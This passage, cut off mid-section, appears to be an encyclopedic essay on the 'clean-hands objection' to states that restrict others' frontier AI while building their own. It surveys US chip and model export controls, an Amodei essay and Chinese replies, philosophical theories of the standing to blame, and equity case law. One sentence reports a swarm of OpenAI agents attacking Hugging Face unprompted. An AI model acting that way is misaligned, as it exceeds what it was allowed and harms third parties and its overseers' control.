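# The clean-hands objection to AI powers that restrict others while building frontier systems

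## What the objection says and where it arises

The clean-hands objection is a moral criticism of states that stop others from developing advanced artificial intelligence while their own companies go on developing it. People who raise it argue that such a state has lost the moral standing to enforce the limit because it does not follow it. They can accept that the technology is dangerous and that somebody ought to restrain it, while disputing that such a state may do so.

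Moral standing is the position a person or institution must be in to blame others, make demands of them or enforce rules against them. A complaint can be true even if the person making it lacks standing, as when a judge who takes bribes correctly finds that a defendant took one. Philosophers have rival theories of how someone loses standing.

A frontier system is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. An AI power is a state whose territory, firms and supply chains let it build frontier systems and hinder others from building them. Today the AI powers are chiefly the United States and China. An AI power acts as an enforcer when it imposes a limit on others by denial, threat or force. Third parties are the states, firms and developers subject to the limit that had no part in setting it. They include open-weight developers, who publish their model files for anyone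 to download and run.

### Why a few states can hinder the rest

Frontier systems are expensive to build, and most of the chips and cloud services they need come from a few American companies. According to *Silicon Borders*, a Cairo Review essay on AI and global justice, training a modern general-purpose model takes tens of thousands of top-end chips running in parallel for weeks or months. OpenAI's GPT-4, now several generations old, cost about $40 million for the training run alone and over $100 million including research and staff. Nvidia, a Californian company, has roughly 80 percent of the market for training chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also American, control about 65 percent of the market for the cloud services that host AI.

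A well-placed government can therefore obstruct others at several points. It can forbid the sale of advanced chips or the machines that make them, stop cloud companies from renting computing power to foreign customers, and cut off access to finished models. The last is possible because the largest American developers keep their strongest models on their own servers and let customers reach them only through an API (application programming interface), a connection that carries a customer's requests in and the model's answers out. Access to models is easier to control than chips, because a company can close an API connection at once, while chips slip through loopholes and nobody can recall them once they have arrived.

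Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the AI company Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with Chinese developers, but Chinese practice supports the claim. Chan told a House committee that Chinese laboratories were turning to more efficient algorithms and engineering because export controls, weaker domestic chips and scarcer capital left them short of computing power. Companies also restrict access themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic barred users in China and any firm, wherever located, that is majority-owned by Chinese entities.

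China also has leverage, above all through the rare earths used in high-tech products such as guided missiles and drones. Bloomberg reported in *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, published by NDTV, that Xi Jinping has used this leverage to make Donald Trump retreat from three-digit tariffs and to block a proposed rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under US sanctions. So far Beijing has used it to bargain over trade and sanctions, not to stop others from building frontier AI.

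Restrictions range from bureaucratic to violent. The mildest is a licence requirement. Harsher measures include outright refusal, blacklisting named firms, suddenly withdrawing a service, and pressing other countries to join a boycott. The most extreme is threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects, which some strategists have proposed as a form of deterrence but neither government has declared as policy. Fear of sabotage is already part of the debate. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might try to disrupt the American effort if it thought US companies were close to human-level AI.

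### What is in force and what is only proposed

The American chip controls, which are in force, are the clearest case of one AI power limiting another. The United States began restricting exports of high-end AI chips to China in October 2022. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply them to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if delivery is elsewhere. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, restated that requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026.

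It had reason to, because a year earlier the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule, a Biden-era framework that limited chip exports to all but 18 countries, which left the position of Chinese subsidiaries abroad unclear. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites a single anonymous industry source, who estimated that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked entities in the meantime. The guidance still let data centres keep running the chips they had already installed.

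US export controls have loosened as well as tightened. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, a rule effective 15 January 2026 has US officials review sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, where they previously presumed refusal. Exporters must meet several conditions, including third-party testing in the United States, safeguards against remote use by unauthorised customers, and certification that enough chips remain for American buyers. The supply condition matters for the clean-hands objection because a rule meant only to keep a dangerous capability from spreading would not need to ensure that American builders had enough chips first.

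Control over models is newer and less settled. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* records that the company responded by switching the models off for every customer, and treats the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. According to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June. Officials have still shown that they can issue another. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, goes further and describes a de facto licensing regime in which US authorities decide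 which models the public may use, which only approved users may have, and which nobody may. Even the regime he describes governs who may use a model and does not limit what an American company may build.

MacCarthy also reports that China is moving towards a similar system, in which only approved users could access the most capable Chinese models. He names no Chinese law or decree, so this claim deserves less confidence than those about the American orders, which have dates and texts. The later *China's AI runs on American chips* (80,000 Hours, autumn 2026) also casts some doubt on it, because it still describes most of the leading Chinese companies as publishing their best models for anyone to download.

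Other measures remain proposals. A bipartisan bill in Congress would curb Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips through foreign data centres. Analysts have discussed an executive order against Chinese models in the United States. As of September 2026, the administration had held back from sanctioning the Chinese firms it accuses of copying American systems.

The United States and China have no joint scheme for enforcing AI limits against third parties, but the United States leads a grouping that leaves China out. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes a November declaration in which the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name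 for AI.) The Chinese foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. A joint US-Chinese enforcement regime is hypothetical for now, and the objection has to be tested on it separately.

### The exchange of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that brought the objection into the open. Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and that democratic governments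 try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training.

In the same essay, Amodei asks the United States to hold China back by refusing it advanced chips, cracking down on smuggling, and stopping "unauthorized distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model without permission. He wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible".

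As Bauschard reports the argument, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead; if they slow by more, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party overtake them. If American firms are six months ahead, they can devote up to six months to safety work before China draws level, and anything that slows China gives them more time. Amodei expected his measures, if Washington carried them out well, to widen the lead significantly over three to five years.

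Chinese state media replied within days. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called the plan "hypocritical and short-sighted" and described it as a scheme to cut China off first and negotiate afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, a China Daily editorial compared the proposed coordination among American companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said in the same article that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models partly to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage.

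These are different complaints, and only some of them belong to the clean-hands objection. A commercial motive would give readers a reason to distrust Amodei's account of the danger, but it would not show that he exempts himself from his own rule. The complaint about who gets a say would stand even if every participant kept the rules. Wanting a stronger position before a negotiation is not strictly contradictory either. Only the charge of hypocrisy bears on standing, and it is only partly fair to Amodei, because he asks his own side to accept limits and his company accepted one before anyone else had to. The limits would still differ in kind, since American firms would keep advancing at a slower pace that they and their government had agreed to, while Chinese firms would slow down because someone else had cut off their supplies. Amodei (2026) followed in November with proposed principles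 for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

A private executive cannot impose export controls, however. The US government would enforce them, and Trump attacked the call to slow down while agreeing with Amodei that China must not catch up. His administration thus keeps the restrictions on others but declines restraint at home, so it seems to be the clearest target for the objection. But much depends on the reason officials give. They are breaking their own rule if they restrict China because frontier AI is too dangerous to build quickly. Restricting China in order to win may be selfish or reckless, but it is not hypocritical about danger.

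The objection also applies to China. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones, despite a roughly sixteenfold American advantage in computing power, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months. That is close enough to count as building at the frontier. Chinese regulators have acknowledged that AI may go beyond human control, yet China continues to build it, so its government is poorly placed to criticize a rival for doing the same. It has a stronger case when it complains of being denied chips, since it does not currently restrict others' access to the means of building frontier AI nearly as much as the United States does.

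### The complaint from outside both powers

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to hold a standing dialogue on AI, called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

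This looked like the beginning of a cartel to some observers in other countries. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a commentary in an Indian newspaper, contrasts the dialogue with a declaration that 22 political leaders had launched at the United Nations days earlier. The leaders asked for mandatory testing of frontier models, shared reporting of serious incidents, and consideration of a UN body that could set standards and verify compliance. Neither AI power signed the declaration. The commentator fears that bilateral talks about stability could grow into an effort to set rules for everyone, with terms such as "incident" and "capability threshold" already fixed, but concedes that the two governments compete for markets and that their rivalry may limit any collusion.

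The Cairo Review's essay grounds this worry in theories of global justice. Almost every country except the United States and China depends on AI infrastructure that someone else can shut off, and the essay argues that such control can be coercive and can deny poorer countries fair gains from trade. Clean hands would not be enough to meet this objection. An AI power that stopped building frontier systems would answer the charge of hypocrisy but would still owe the excluded countries a justification for deciding what they may have.

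The November exchange offered little basis for the duopoly complaint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Experts who spoke to VOA did not expect comprehensive governance to be discussed. The emergency notification mechanism was still not operational in mid-November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

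Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives two accounts of what the leaders said about AI. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged joint work to keep AI under human control. Neither account includes a limit on building frontier systems or a rule for third countries. Bessent also said the United States would restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

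## How hypocrisy can cost someone the standing to blame

People can answer an accusation by denying that they did the thing, or by admitting it and offering a justification or an excuse. They can also say, without disputing the accusation, that this particular accuser is in no position to make it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen examined this last kind of answer in *Casting the First Stone* (2006). Nobody should press a false accusation, but when an accusation is true and one accuser may not make it, everyone else still may.

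Cohen gave two grounds for silencing an accuser. The first, "look who's talking", applies when the accuser has done something similar or worse. In his example, Shapiro scolds Goldstein for missing an evening at the club, and Goldstein replies that Shapiro missed two the week before. The second, "you're involved in it yourself", applies when the accuser ordered the act, asked for it, provoked it or supplied the means. A Nazi officer cannot condemn a subordinate for obeying the officer's own order, although outsiders can. Cohen thought this second ground could hold even if the accuser's part in the act was not wrong in itself.

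Both grounds could apply to an AI power. It builds the kind of system it forbids others to build, and its companies may have started the race it now wants to stop, or sold chips to its rivals. Courts have a similar maxim about litigants with unclean hands, but philosophers mean something broader by standing.

Cohen considered Israel's condemnation of Palestinian terrorism during the Intifada out of place. In a reply also called *Casting the first stone*, Statman (2023) argues that people have good reason to ignore a condemnation that does not come from a genuine commitment to the values at stake. He thinks anger drove Cohen's essay, so Cohen had no standing to condemn Israel's condemnation. On this view, standing depends on motive as well as past conduct. If Statman is right, a company that called for limits on its rivals only to protect its market would lack standing even if it followed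 those limits itself. But motives are hard to establish, and anger is weak evidence of a bad one, because people who care about a value usually get angry when someone violates it.

An everyday case helps to compare the philosophers' rival theories. During a drought, a town bans watering lawns. Ruth catches her neighbour Tom watering his and angrily tells him off, although she waters her own at night and sees nothing wrong with that. Tom has no excuse, but he can still ask who she is to complain.

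### Hypocrisy as a denial of equality

R. Jay Wallace argues in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010) that hypocritical blame violates the equal standing of persons. Everyone has an interest in avoiding other people's disapproval, and those who break moral rules give up their protection from it. Ruth treats Tom as having given up his protection but behaves as if she still had hers, and so counts her own interests for more than his. Wallace does not require blamers to have a spotless record, but he thinks that blaming someone commits them to examining their own conduct and bringing it into line, which the hypocrite fails to do.

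Critics have found two difficulties here. The first is that anger can seem hypocritical even when its target suffers no disapproval, as when Ruth fumes at Tom in private. Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, adds that people can be hypocritically indignant at a villain in a television series, who has no interests at all. The second difficulty concerns the supposed duty of self-examination, which Todd also doubts. If the duty is loose and general, a hypocrite might satisfy it on other occasions and do nothing wrong on this one. If every act of blame triggers the duty, as every promise creates a duty to keep that promise, then ordinary decent people violate it constantly. For example, someone whose friend forgets to collect her from the airport may blame the friend without first examining her own conscience. The first difficulty matters little for governments,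 whose condemnations are public and do their targets real harm, but the second applies to them as much as to anyone.

Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, also appeal to equality but locate the fault in the hypocrite's dispositions. A hypocrite has broken a norm and has what they call a differential blaming disposition: she is disposed to blame others for breaking it, is not disposed to blame herself, and has no justifiable reason for the difference. From this they derive the loss of standing in steps:

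1. A hypocrite about some norm has a differential blaming disposition about it.
2. Having that disposition means rejecting, at least implicitly, the impartiality of morality where that norm is concerned.
3. Impartiality follows from the equality of persons, so whoever rejects the first rejects the second.
4. The equality of persons is what gives anyone the right to blame others for breaking the norm.
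5. Whoever rejects the ground of a right forfeits the right, unless it is inalienable.
6. The hypocrite therefore forfeits the right to blame others for breaking that norm.

The forfeit covers only the norm in question. Ruth may still blame Tom for dumping rubbish in her garden.

The argument depends most on its fifth step. Fritz and Miller support it with the case of a son who disowns his parents and returns years later to claim his inheritance. He gave up the relationship on which his claim rested when he left the family. But the son ended that relationship, or tried to, while Ruth cannot end the equality of persons by ignoring it. If equality itself grounds her right to blame, as Fritz and Miller insist, it still does so after she rejects it. Someone who thinks private property is a fraud still has a complaint when a thief takes her coat. The argument needs a further reason why a person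 may not rely on a principle that she refuses to apply to herself. Many people find that idea plausible, but the inheritance case does not prove it.

The phrase "no justifiable reason" allows for exceptions. If Ruth is a firefighter who must keep the ground around a hydrant wet, she may blame Tom and not herself. Fritz and Miller add that the reason must be real and that the blamer must be responding to it. A mistaken belief that she is special does not preserve her standing, and neither does a good reason that plays no part in her thinking. Governments that restrict frontier AI abroad and permit it at home defend the difference by saying that they are safer custodians, that they have to keep building for now, or that they will accept limits later. On this account, one of those claims must be true and the government must be acting on it.

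### Hypocrisy as a lack of commitment

Todd objects that the argument from equality takes the right to blame from too many people. Suppose Ruth keeps the ban and blames Tom for breaking it, but never blames her friend Paula, who also breaks it. Ruth treats people unequally without good reason, so the argument implies that she loses her right to blame either of them. Fritz and Miller accept this result, but Todd finds it absurd. He imagines terrorists who have attacked Paris telling Western critics that they have no right to complain because they barely noticed a similar attack in Turkey. He argues that the critics, who may well be biased in this way, can admit it and still condemn the murders in Paris. They could not do so if they admitted to killing civilians in the same way themselves.

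Todd distinguishes having a right from using it fairly. Tom can properly complain that Ruth has the standing to blame both him and Paula but uses it only against him. The distinction matters for an AI power that observes a limit itself but enforces it against rivals and not allies. Fritz and Miller would say that this power had lost its standing, while Todd would say that it was enforcing the limit unfairly.

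Todd's own account is simpler. Someone has standing to blame a wrongdoer if, and only if, the blamer is committed to the values that condemn the act. Commitment requires endorsing the value as genuine and having at least some motivation to act on it. Ruth's night-time watering counts against her standing because it is evidence that she does not care about saving water.

Todd uses the same idea to argue that Cohen's second ground reduces to the first. He compares two officers at a Nazi death camp, Steffen and Jonas, each of whom orders a guard to check the fence and raise the alarm if prisoners are escaping. Steffen believes in the regime, while Jonas secretly opposes it. Jonas gives the order because he has to protect his cover, and he picks the guard he thinks most likely to let the prisoners go. In both cases the guard raises the alarm and the prisoners are killed. Both officers share responsibility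 for the deaths, but only Steffen seems to lack the standing to blame the guard. Todd concludes that involvement removes standing only when it reveals a lack of commitment.

Matt King had argued otherwise with a milder case. Charlie takes Linus, who is dieting, to a restaurant next to an excellent ice-cream shop, then scolds him for giving in. King thinks Charlie may have done nothing wrong and yet is badly placed to blame Linus. Todd replies that the scolding grates because Charlie's choice of restaurant suggests he did not care much about the diet. That reading is natural, but King had stipulated that Charlie might have meant well, for instance because he believed Linus needed to face temptation. Intuitions differ on whether anything is still wrong with the scolding if he did. If Todd is right, a country that sold advanced chips before anyone understood the danger would not lose its standing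 to blame through the sale alone, though it might if King is right.

Todd admits that he cannot explain, on the commitment account, why a lack of commitment removes standing. He suggests that this may be a basic moral fact with no further explanation. Fritz and Miller, by contrast, offered an explanation of why hypocrisy removes standing.

Hypocrisy can also cost someone the standing to blame others for a wrong they haven't committed themselves. Todd describes three shopkeepers who are furious at a shoplifter. The first shoplifts himself. The second has set out to do it several times, but his car broke down or the shop was shut. The third wants to but has no way of getting to a suitable shop. Only luck separates them, and Todd holds that luck cannot decide how a person stands with morality, so all three lack the standing to blame the shoplifter.

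Isserow (2022), in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, disagrees about people like the last shopkeeper. She accepts that hypocrisy is a matter of deficient commitment but holds that the deficiency costs someone standing only if it has shown itself somehow, though not necessarily in the same kind of act. A man who routinely makes sexist remarks lacks standing to blame a senior colleague for passing over a woman for promotion, even if he has never had a promotion to give. Isserow also considers someone whose deficiency never surfaced, Thomas Nagel's example of a German who moved to Argentina in 1930 and lived harmlessly but would have become a camp officer had he stayed. On Todd's view, he would lack standing to condemn the men who did become officers. Isserow thinks such rules deny standing to far too many people, since a great many of us would behave badly under enough pressure.

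The dispute between Todd and Isserow matters for countries that cannot build frontier AI, some of which presumably would if they had the chips and the money. According to Todd, such a country's standing to condemn the AI powers as reckless depends on what it would do with the same means. According to Isserow, it has that standing unless it has already shown the same recklessness.

### Doing better than the person one criticizes

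In a later paper, *Let's See You Do Better*, Todd looks for a more general rule behind the one against hypocritical blame. He notices that people demand something like standing even when morality is not involved. A teenager sneers at a classmate's drawing of a dragon, and she tells him to draw a better one. If his dragon is no better, he has to take the sneer back. Todd proposes that one may criticize a person by some standard only if one does better by that standard. Blame is a kind of criticism, so Ruth may not blame Tom, because she is no better than he is at keeping the ban.

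People criticize films they could not make and footballers they could not replace, which is a problem for the rule. Todd answers that such critics are really making a different complaint. On his account, a teacher who tells a professional kitchen fitter that his tiles are crooked means that the fitter is passing off amateur work as professional, which the teacher has never done. Todd calls this move "gymnastics" and concedes that he has little argument for it except that it saves the rule. The move also makes the rule easy to satisfy, because a critic who fails it under one description of the fault can look for another description. A government building frontier AI could say that it objects only to careless building, and would then only have to be more careful than its rivals.

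The rule limits criticism but not advice. Todd quotes a 1940 film in which Thomas Edison tells a workman that his spring is too strong. When the workman challenges him to make a better one, Edison replies that a man can recognize a bad egg without being able to lay one. Ruth could likewise tell Tom that the reservoir is nearly empty and that they both ought to stop. She would be giving him true and useful information without claiming a position above him.

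This rule does not fit easily with Todd's earlier account, because someone may be wholly committed to drawing good dragons and still draw bad ones. He reconciles them by arguing that morality never requires more than people can do, so anyone fully committed to a moral standard will meet it. But his earlier account required only endorsement and some motivation. Many people with both still break rules, and the two accounts have different implications for them.

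Small changes to Ruth's case show where the theories part.

| Ruth's situation | Unfair disposition (Fritz and Miller) | Commitment (Todd, earlier) | "Be better" (Todd, later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She waters at night and feels no guilt | No standing | No standing | No standing |
| She waters as much as Tom but feels awful every time and wants to stop | Standing | Standing | No standing |
| She waters once a week without guilt; Tom waters daily | No standing | Depends on whether the ban moves her at all | Standing |
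| She keeps the ban and blames Tom, but excuses her friend | No standing | Standing, unfairly used | Standing |
| She keeps the ban only because her tap is broken | No standing | No standing | Unclear |

The second row is based on Fritz and Miller's example of a woman who often lies and hates herself for it. They think she may still blame other liars because she holds herself to the same standard. The third is based on their claim that the size of the critic's own fault does not matter. On their view, someone who cheated on a spelling quiz and feels no guilt about it may not blame someone who cheated on a law school admission test. In the last row, Ruth has not broken the norm, so she is not a hypocrite by their definition, but the steps of their argument still imply that she loses her standing.

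An AI power that builds more slowly than its rivals is like the Ruth who waters once a week. Whether it has standing to complain depends on which theory is right.

### What the target may ignore

These theories explain why standing is lost. Ori Herstein, in *Understanding Standing* (2017), asks what follows for the person being addressed. A demand can give someone a reason to comply in addition to the reasons they already had. A child told to put on a coat has the cold as one reason and the parent's instruction as another. O'Brien and Whelan (2022), in *Hypocrisy in Politics*, describe the second sort roughly as "because I asked" reasons. Herstein thinks the person addressed may set these aside when the speaker lacks standing.

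Tom may therefore disregard Ruth's demand that he stop, but he must still take account of the drought, which was a reason to turn off the tap before she spoke. Similarly, a state may disregard a hypocritical demand to stop building dangerous AI, but if the technology is as dangerous as the enforcer claims, the state still has that reason to stop.

Herstein's view is compatible with any of the explanations of how standing disappears. On this view, the target may ignore a demand from a speaker without standing, but it doesn't follow that the speaker had a duty not to make it. The view also leaves open whether such a speaker may use force, which requires a separate argument.

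### The sceptics

Some philosophers doubt that standing exists, or that hypocrisy removes it. Macalester Bell, in *The Standing to Blame* (2013), points out that people are often mean, petty or arrogant when they blame others. These are moral faults, but nobody thinks they cancel the right to blame, and she sees no reason to treat hypocrisy differently. Hypocritical blame can also do good. Tom may learn from Ruth's outburst that his neighbours can see him, or that the ban is serious, just as well as he would from someone blameless. Bell also worries that if a clean record were necessary, almost nobody could blame anyone, because nearly everyone has lied or cheated.

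Fritz and Miller can answer the last point, because they think past wrongdoing does not remove standing if the wrongdoer now judges herself as she judges others. They reply to the first that an arrogant person can hold herself to the same rules as everyone else and merely feel superior for keeping them, while a hypocrite cannot. They also accuse Bell of confusing the value of blame with the right to blame. But they allow that blame without standing can still be appropriate if the consequences of silence would be dire enough, which brings them closer to Bell's view that a hypocrite's useful criticism is in order.

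An anonymous referee suggested to Todd that perhaps the only thing wrong with Ruth is that she fails to blame herself. On this view, her anger at Tom is appropriate, and she should also be angry at herself. Todd replies with the example of a colleague who never answers emails on time and never feels bad about it. This is already annoying, but it becomes more annoying when he complains about someone else's late reply, so Todd concludes that the complaint must add something objectionable. The referee could answer that the complaint only makes the colleague's lack of self-criticism harder to overlook, and that our greater annoyance does not show that there is a second wrong.

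Daniela Dover, in *The Walk and the Talk* (2019), rejects any general ban on criticizing others for what one does oneself. She challenges the assumption that criticism must be either a punishment or a lesson from a superior. Two people with the same fault can criticize each other and both learn something. King's *Attending to Blame* (2020) explains the fault in hypocritical blame as misplaced attention, without appealing to a lost right to blame. On this account, the hypocrite is paying attention to the wrong thing, as Ruth does when she should be thinking about her own hose.

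These arguments are strongest when people can answer each other's criticism, and weaker when the critic can force the other to comply. Dover's account of mutual correction fits two neighbours who can each criticise the other, but it doesn't fit as well when one of them controls the other's water supply.

### Whether accusing politicians of hypocrisy helps

O'Brien and Whelan leave open how bad hypocrisy is but argue that, in politics, calling it out is worse than the hypocrisy itself, mainly because the accusation is irrelevant to the claim under discussion. When critics pointed out that a student campaigning to remove a statue of Cecil Rhodes from Oxford held a Rhodes scholarship, some of them wrongly treated this as a reason to keep the statue. Likewise, a chief medical officer's breaking lockdown to visit her second home has no bearing on whether lockdown was good policy. The accusation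 also lumps together lying, self-deception, double standards and weakness of will, which are not equally bad.

O'Brien and Whelan add that democracy makes some inconsistency inevitable, because politicians have to compromise, appeal to people who disagree with one another and support positions they do not fully share. Demanding candour would often force people to reveal private matters, and O'Brien and Whelan argue that this frequently harms women more than men.

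Jessica Isserow and Colin Klein had earlier argued the opposite, that the threat of being exposed as a hypocrite is good for moral debate. They also suggested that hypocrisy can sometimes be relevant to assessing a claim, because it casts doubt on the speaker's judgment. If an expert who calls a food poisonous eats it every day, we may reasonably wonder whether she believes what she says. We could ask the same about a government that calls frontier AI too dangerous for others while encouraging its own companies to build it. Its conduct is some evidence about what its officials believe, though not about whether the danger is real.

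Much of O'Brien and Whelan's case depends on the harm to people who are shut out of public debate when they are dismissed as hypocrites. The US government, with its export controls, is in no danger of that. But their point that a charge of hypocrisy changes the subject also applies here. When Global Times called Amodei's plan hypocritical, it gave readers no reason to think that AI was any safer than he said.

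### What people dislike in hypocrites

Psychologists have also asked why people dislike hypocrites so much more than ordinary wrongdoers. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand (2017) tested the idea that hypocrites mislead others about themselves. When hypocrites condemn an act, they suggest that they don't commit it, and so take credit for virtue they lack.

In the first of five studies, people who condemned wrongdoing came across as morally better. In the second, condemnation did this more convincingly than a plain statement that one behaves well. In the third, participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who had lied outright about their own good behaviour. In the fourth, participants did not hold the inconsistency against "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act but admitted to committing it themselves. In the fifth, hypocrites who confessed to some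 unrelated wrong got no such benefit, so an admission helped only if it corrected the false impression.

These results explain why people dislike hypocrites, but they don't settle who has a right to blame. If Ruth openly tells Tom "I water mine too, but you should stop," she deceives nobody and might escape the contempt reserved for frauds. She still exempts herself from the rule, which is what Wallace, and Fritz and Miller, object to. The studies also concerned how people judge individuals. Everybody knows that American and Chinese companies build frontier systems, so deception cannot be the main thing third parties resent about the AI powers. If they resent the exemption itself, the equality accounts describe their complaint better than the experiments do.

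### How standing returns

On nearly every account, standing can return. For Fritz and Miller, it returns when the blamer loses the unfair disposition, so Ruth has to become someone who would blame herself as readily as she blames Tom. This usually happens because she recognizes her fault, but they allow that it can also happen as her character matures, even if she has forgotten the original offence. She does not have to confess or apologize. Strictly, she does not even have to stop watering, as the case of the guilt-ridden liar shows. The title of Benjamin Rossi's reply, *Feeling Badly Is Not Good Enough* (2020), states the natural objection. Wallace asks blamers to bring their conduct into harmony with their blame, so he would presumably also find remorse without any effort to change insufficient.

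Todd considers a man called Paul, who abandoned his wife and baby at 25 to travel the world. By 45 he has returned to them and become a devoted husband and father, and he is indignant when he hears of a young man doing what he once did. On the commitment account, Paul has the standing to blame him, which he regained as soon as he became committed. His past still limits how he can express that blame. He cannot say that he does not understand how anyone could do such a thing, because he does understand it.

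Other people may be slower to accept him. Todd compares Paul with a film critic who praised a film that everyone later agreed was a disaster. She can admit the mistake at once, but readers will keep doubting her taste until she has built a better record. Reformed wrongdoers face similar doubts, and it may be wiser for them to keep quiet for a while even if they have the right to speak. An apology can help, although none of these accounts makes it a condition of standing. By apologizing, wrongdoers tell other people that they have changed, and those people must then decide whether to believe them.

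Under the stricter "be better" norm, remorse, confession and apology do not give Ruth standing to blame Tom unless she waters less than he does. If doing better restores her standing, then on Herstein's view Tom would no longer be free to dismiss her demand. Governments are easier to judge by this test than by the others, because outsiders can check whether a state has limited its own companies but can only guess at what its officials would blame themselves for.

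## The clean-hands rule in law

Courts also face complainants who are right about someone else's wrongdoing but have behaved badly themselves. English judges developed a maxim for such cases: "he who comes into equity must come with clean hands". Equity is the body of rules that arose in the Court of Chancery, which could order people to do something or stop doing it when the ordinary courts could usually only award money. American courts inherited these rules. Nobody has an automatic right to an equitable order, such as an injunction forbidding some activity. The judge decides whether fairness calls for one, and may refuse a claimant who has acted unfairly in the same matter.

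Chafee (1949), in *Coming into Equity with Clean Hands*, called the clean-hands rule the "most amusing maxim of equity". He doubted that it was a single principle and thought judges had grouped separate rules under one phrase. Still, two American patent cases show fairly clearly how judges use it.

### Two patent cases

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Keystone Driller Co. v. General Excavator Co.* (1933) involved a bribe to protect a patent. Keystone owned five patents on ditch-digging machinery. Its general manager, Downie, knew that a man in Joplin, Missouri, might have used one of the inventions before Downie applied to patent it, which could have made the patent invalid. Downie paid the man to swear that the earlier use had been an abandoned experiment and to keep the details secret. With this evidence hidden, Keystone won a case against another manufacturer in January 1929. Nine days later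 it sued two more companies and cited that victory when it asked for immediate injunctions. The trial judge refused the injunctions on condition that both companies post bonds.

He later found Downie's conduct highly reprehensible but irrelevant, since Keystone had suppressed nothing in the new cases. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Keystone had used the tainted victory to gain an advantage over the new defendants and the patents covered parts of the same machine. It upheld the dismissal of the claims on all five patents.

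Justice Butler's opinion also limits the rule to misconduct that has an "immediate and necessary relation" to what the claimant is asking for. Keystone would not have lost its case if Downie had merely cheated at cards. A federal appeals court narrowed the rule further in 1963, explaining that dirty hands matter when the claimant "dirtied them in acquiring the right he now asserts", a passage that the citation database Syfert records from later rulings.

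The U.S. Supreme Court's *Precision Instrument Manufacturing Co. et al. v. Automotive Maintenance Machinery Co* (1945) concerned a claimant who had concealed somebody else's lie. Kenneth Larson applied for a patent on a wrench and gave false dates to make his invention seem older than Automotive's. A former Automotive employee, who had secretly worked with Larson while still employed there, confessed to the company in an 83-page sworn statement. Automotive's attorney believed him, but outside lawyers advised that the evidence was too weak to prove perjury, and Automotive did not report the matter to the Patent Office or a prosecutor. It settled with Larson, took over his application, obtained a patent from it, and got him and his company, Precision, to acknowledge the patent's validity. When Precision began making a new wrench, Automotive sued.

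The Court threw the suit out, although this helped the side that had committed the perjury. Justice Murphy wrote that a court of equity refuses to help a claimant tainted by bad faith, "however improper may have been the behavior of the defendant". A court that helped such a claimant would become an accomplice. He added that the misconduct need not be a crime, or even grounds for a lawsuit.

Murphy emphasized the public interest. A patent is an exception to the general rule against monopolies, so people outside the lawsuit also have an interest in whether its owner obtained it honestly. By refusing to enforce Automotive's patents, the U.S. Supreme Court stopped a wrongdoer from profiting and also protected the public from harm. Three years earlier, in *Morton Salt v. Suppiger*, the Court had said more generally that courts may refuse to help someone who is using a right against the public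 interest.

### What a refusal leaves undecided

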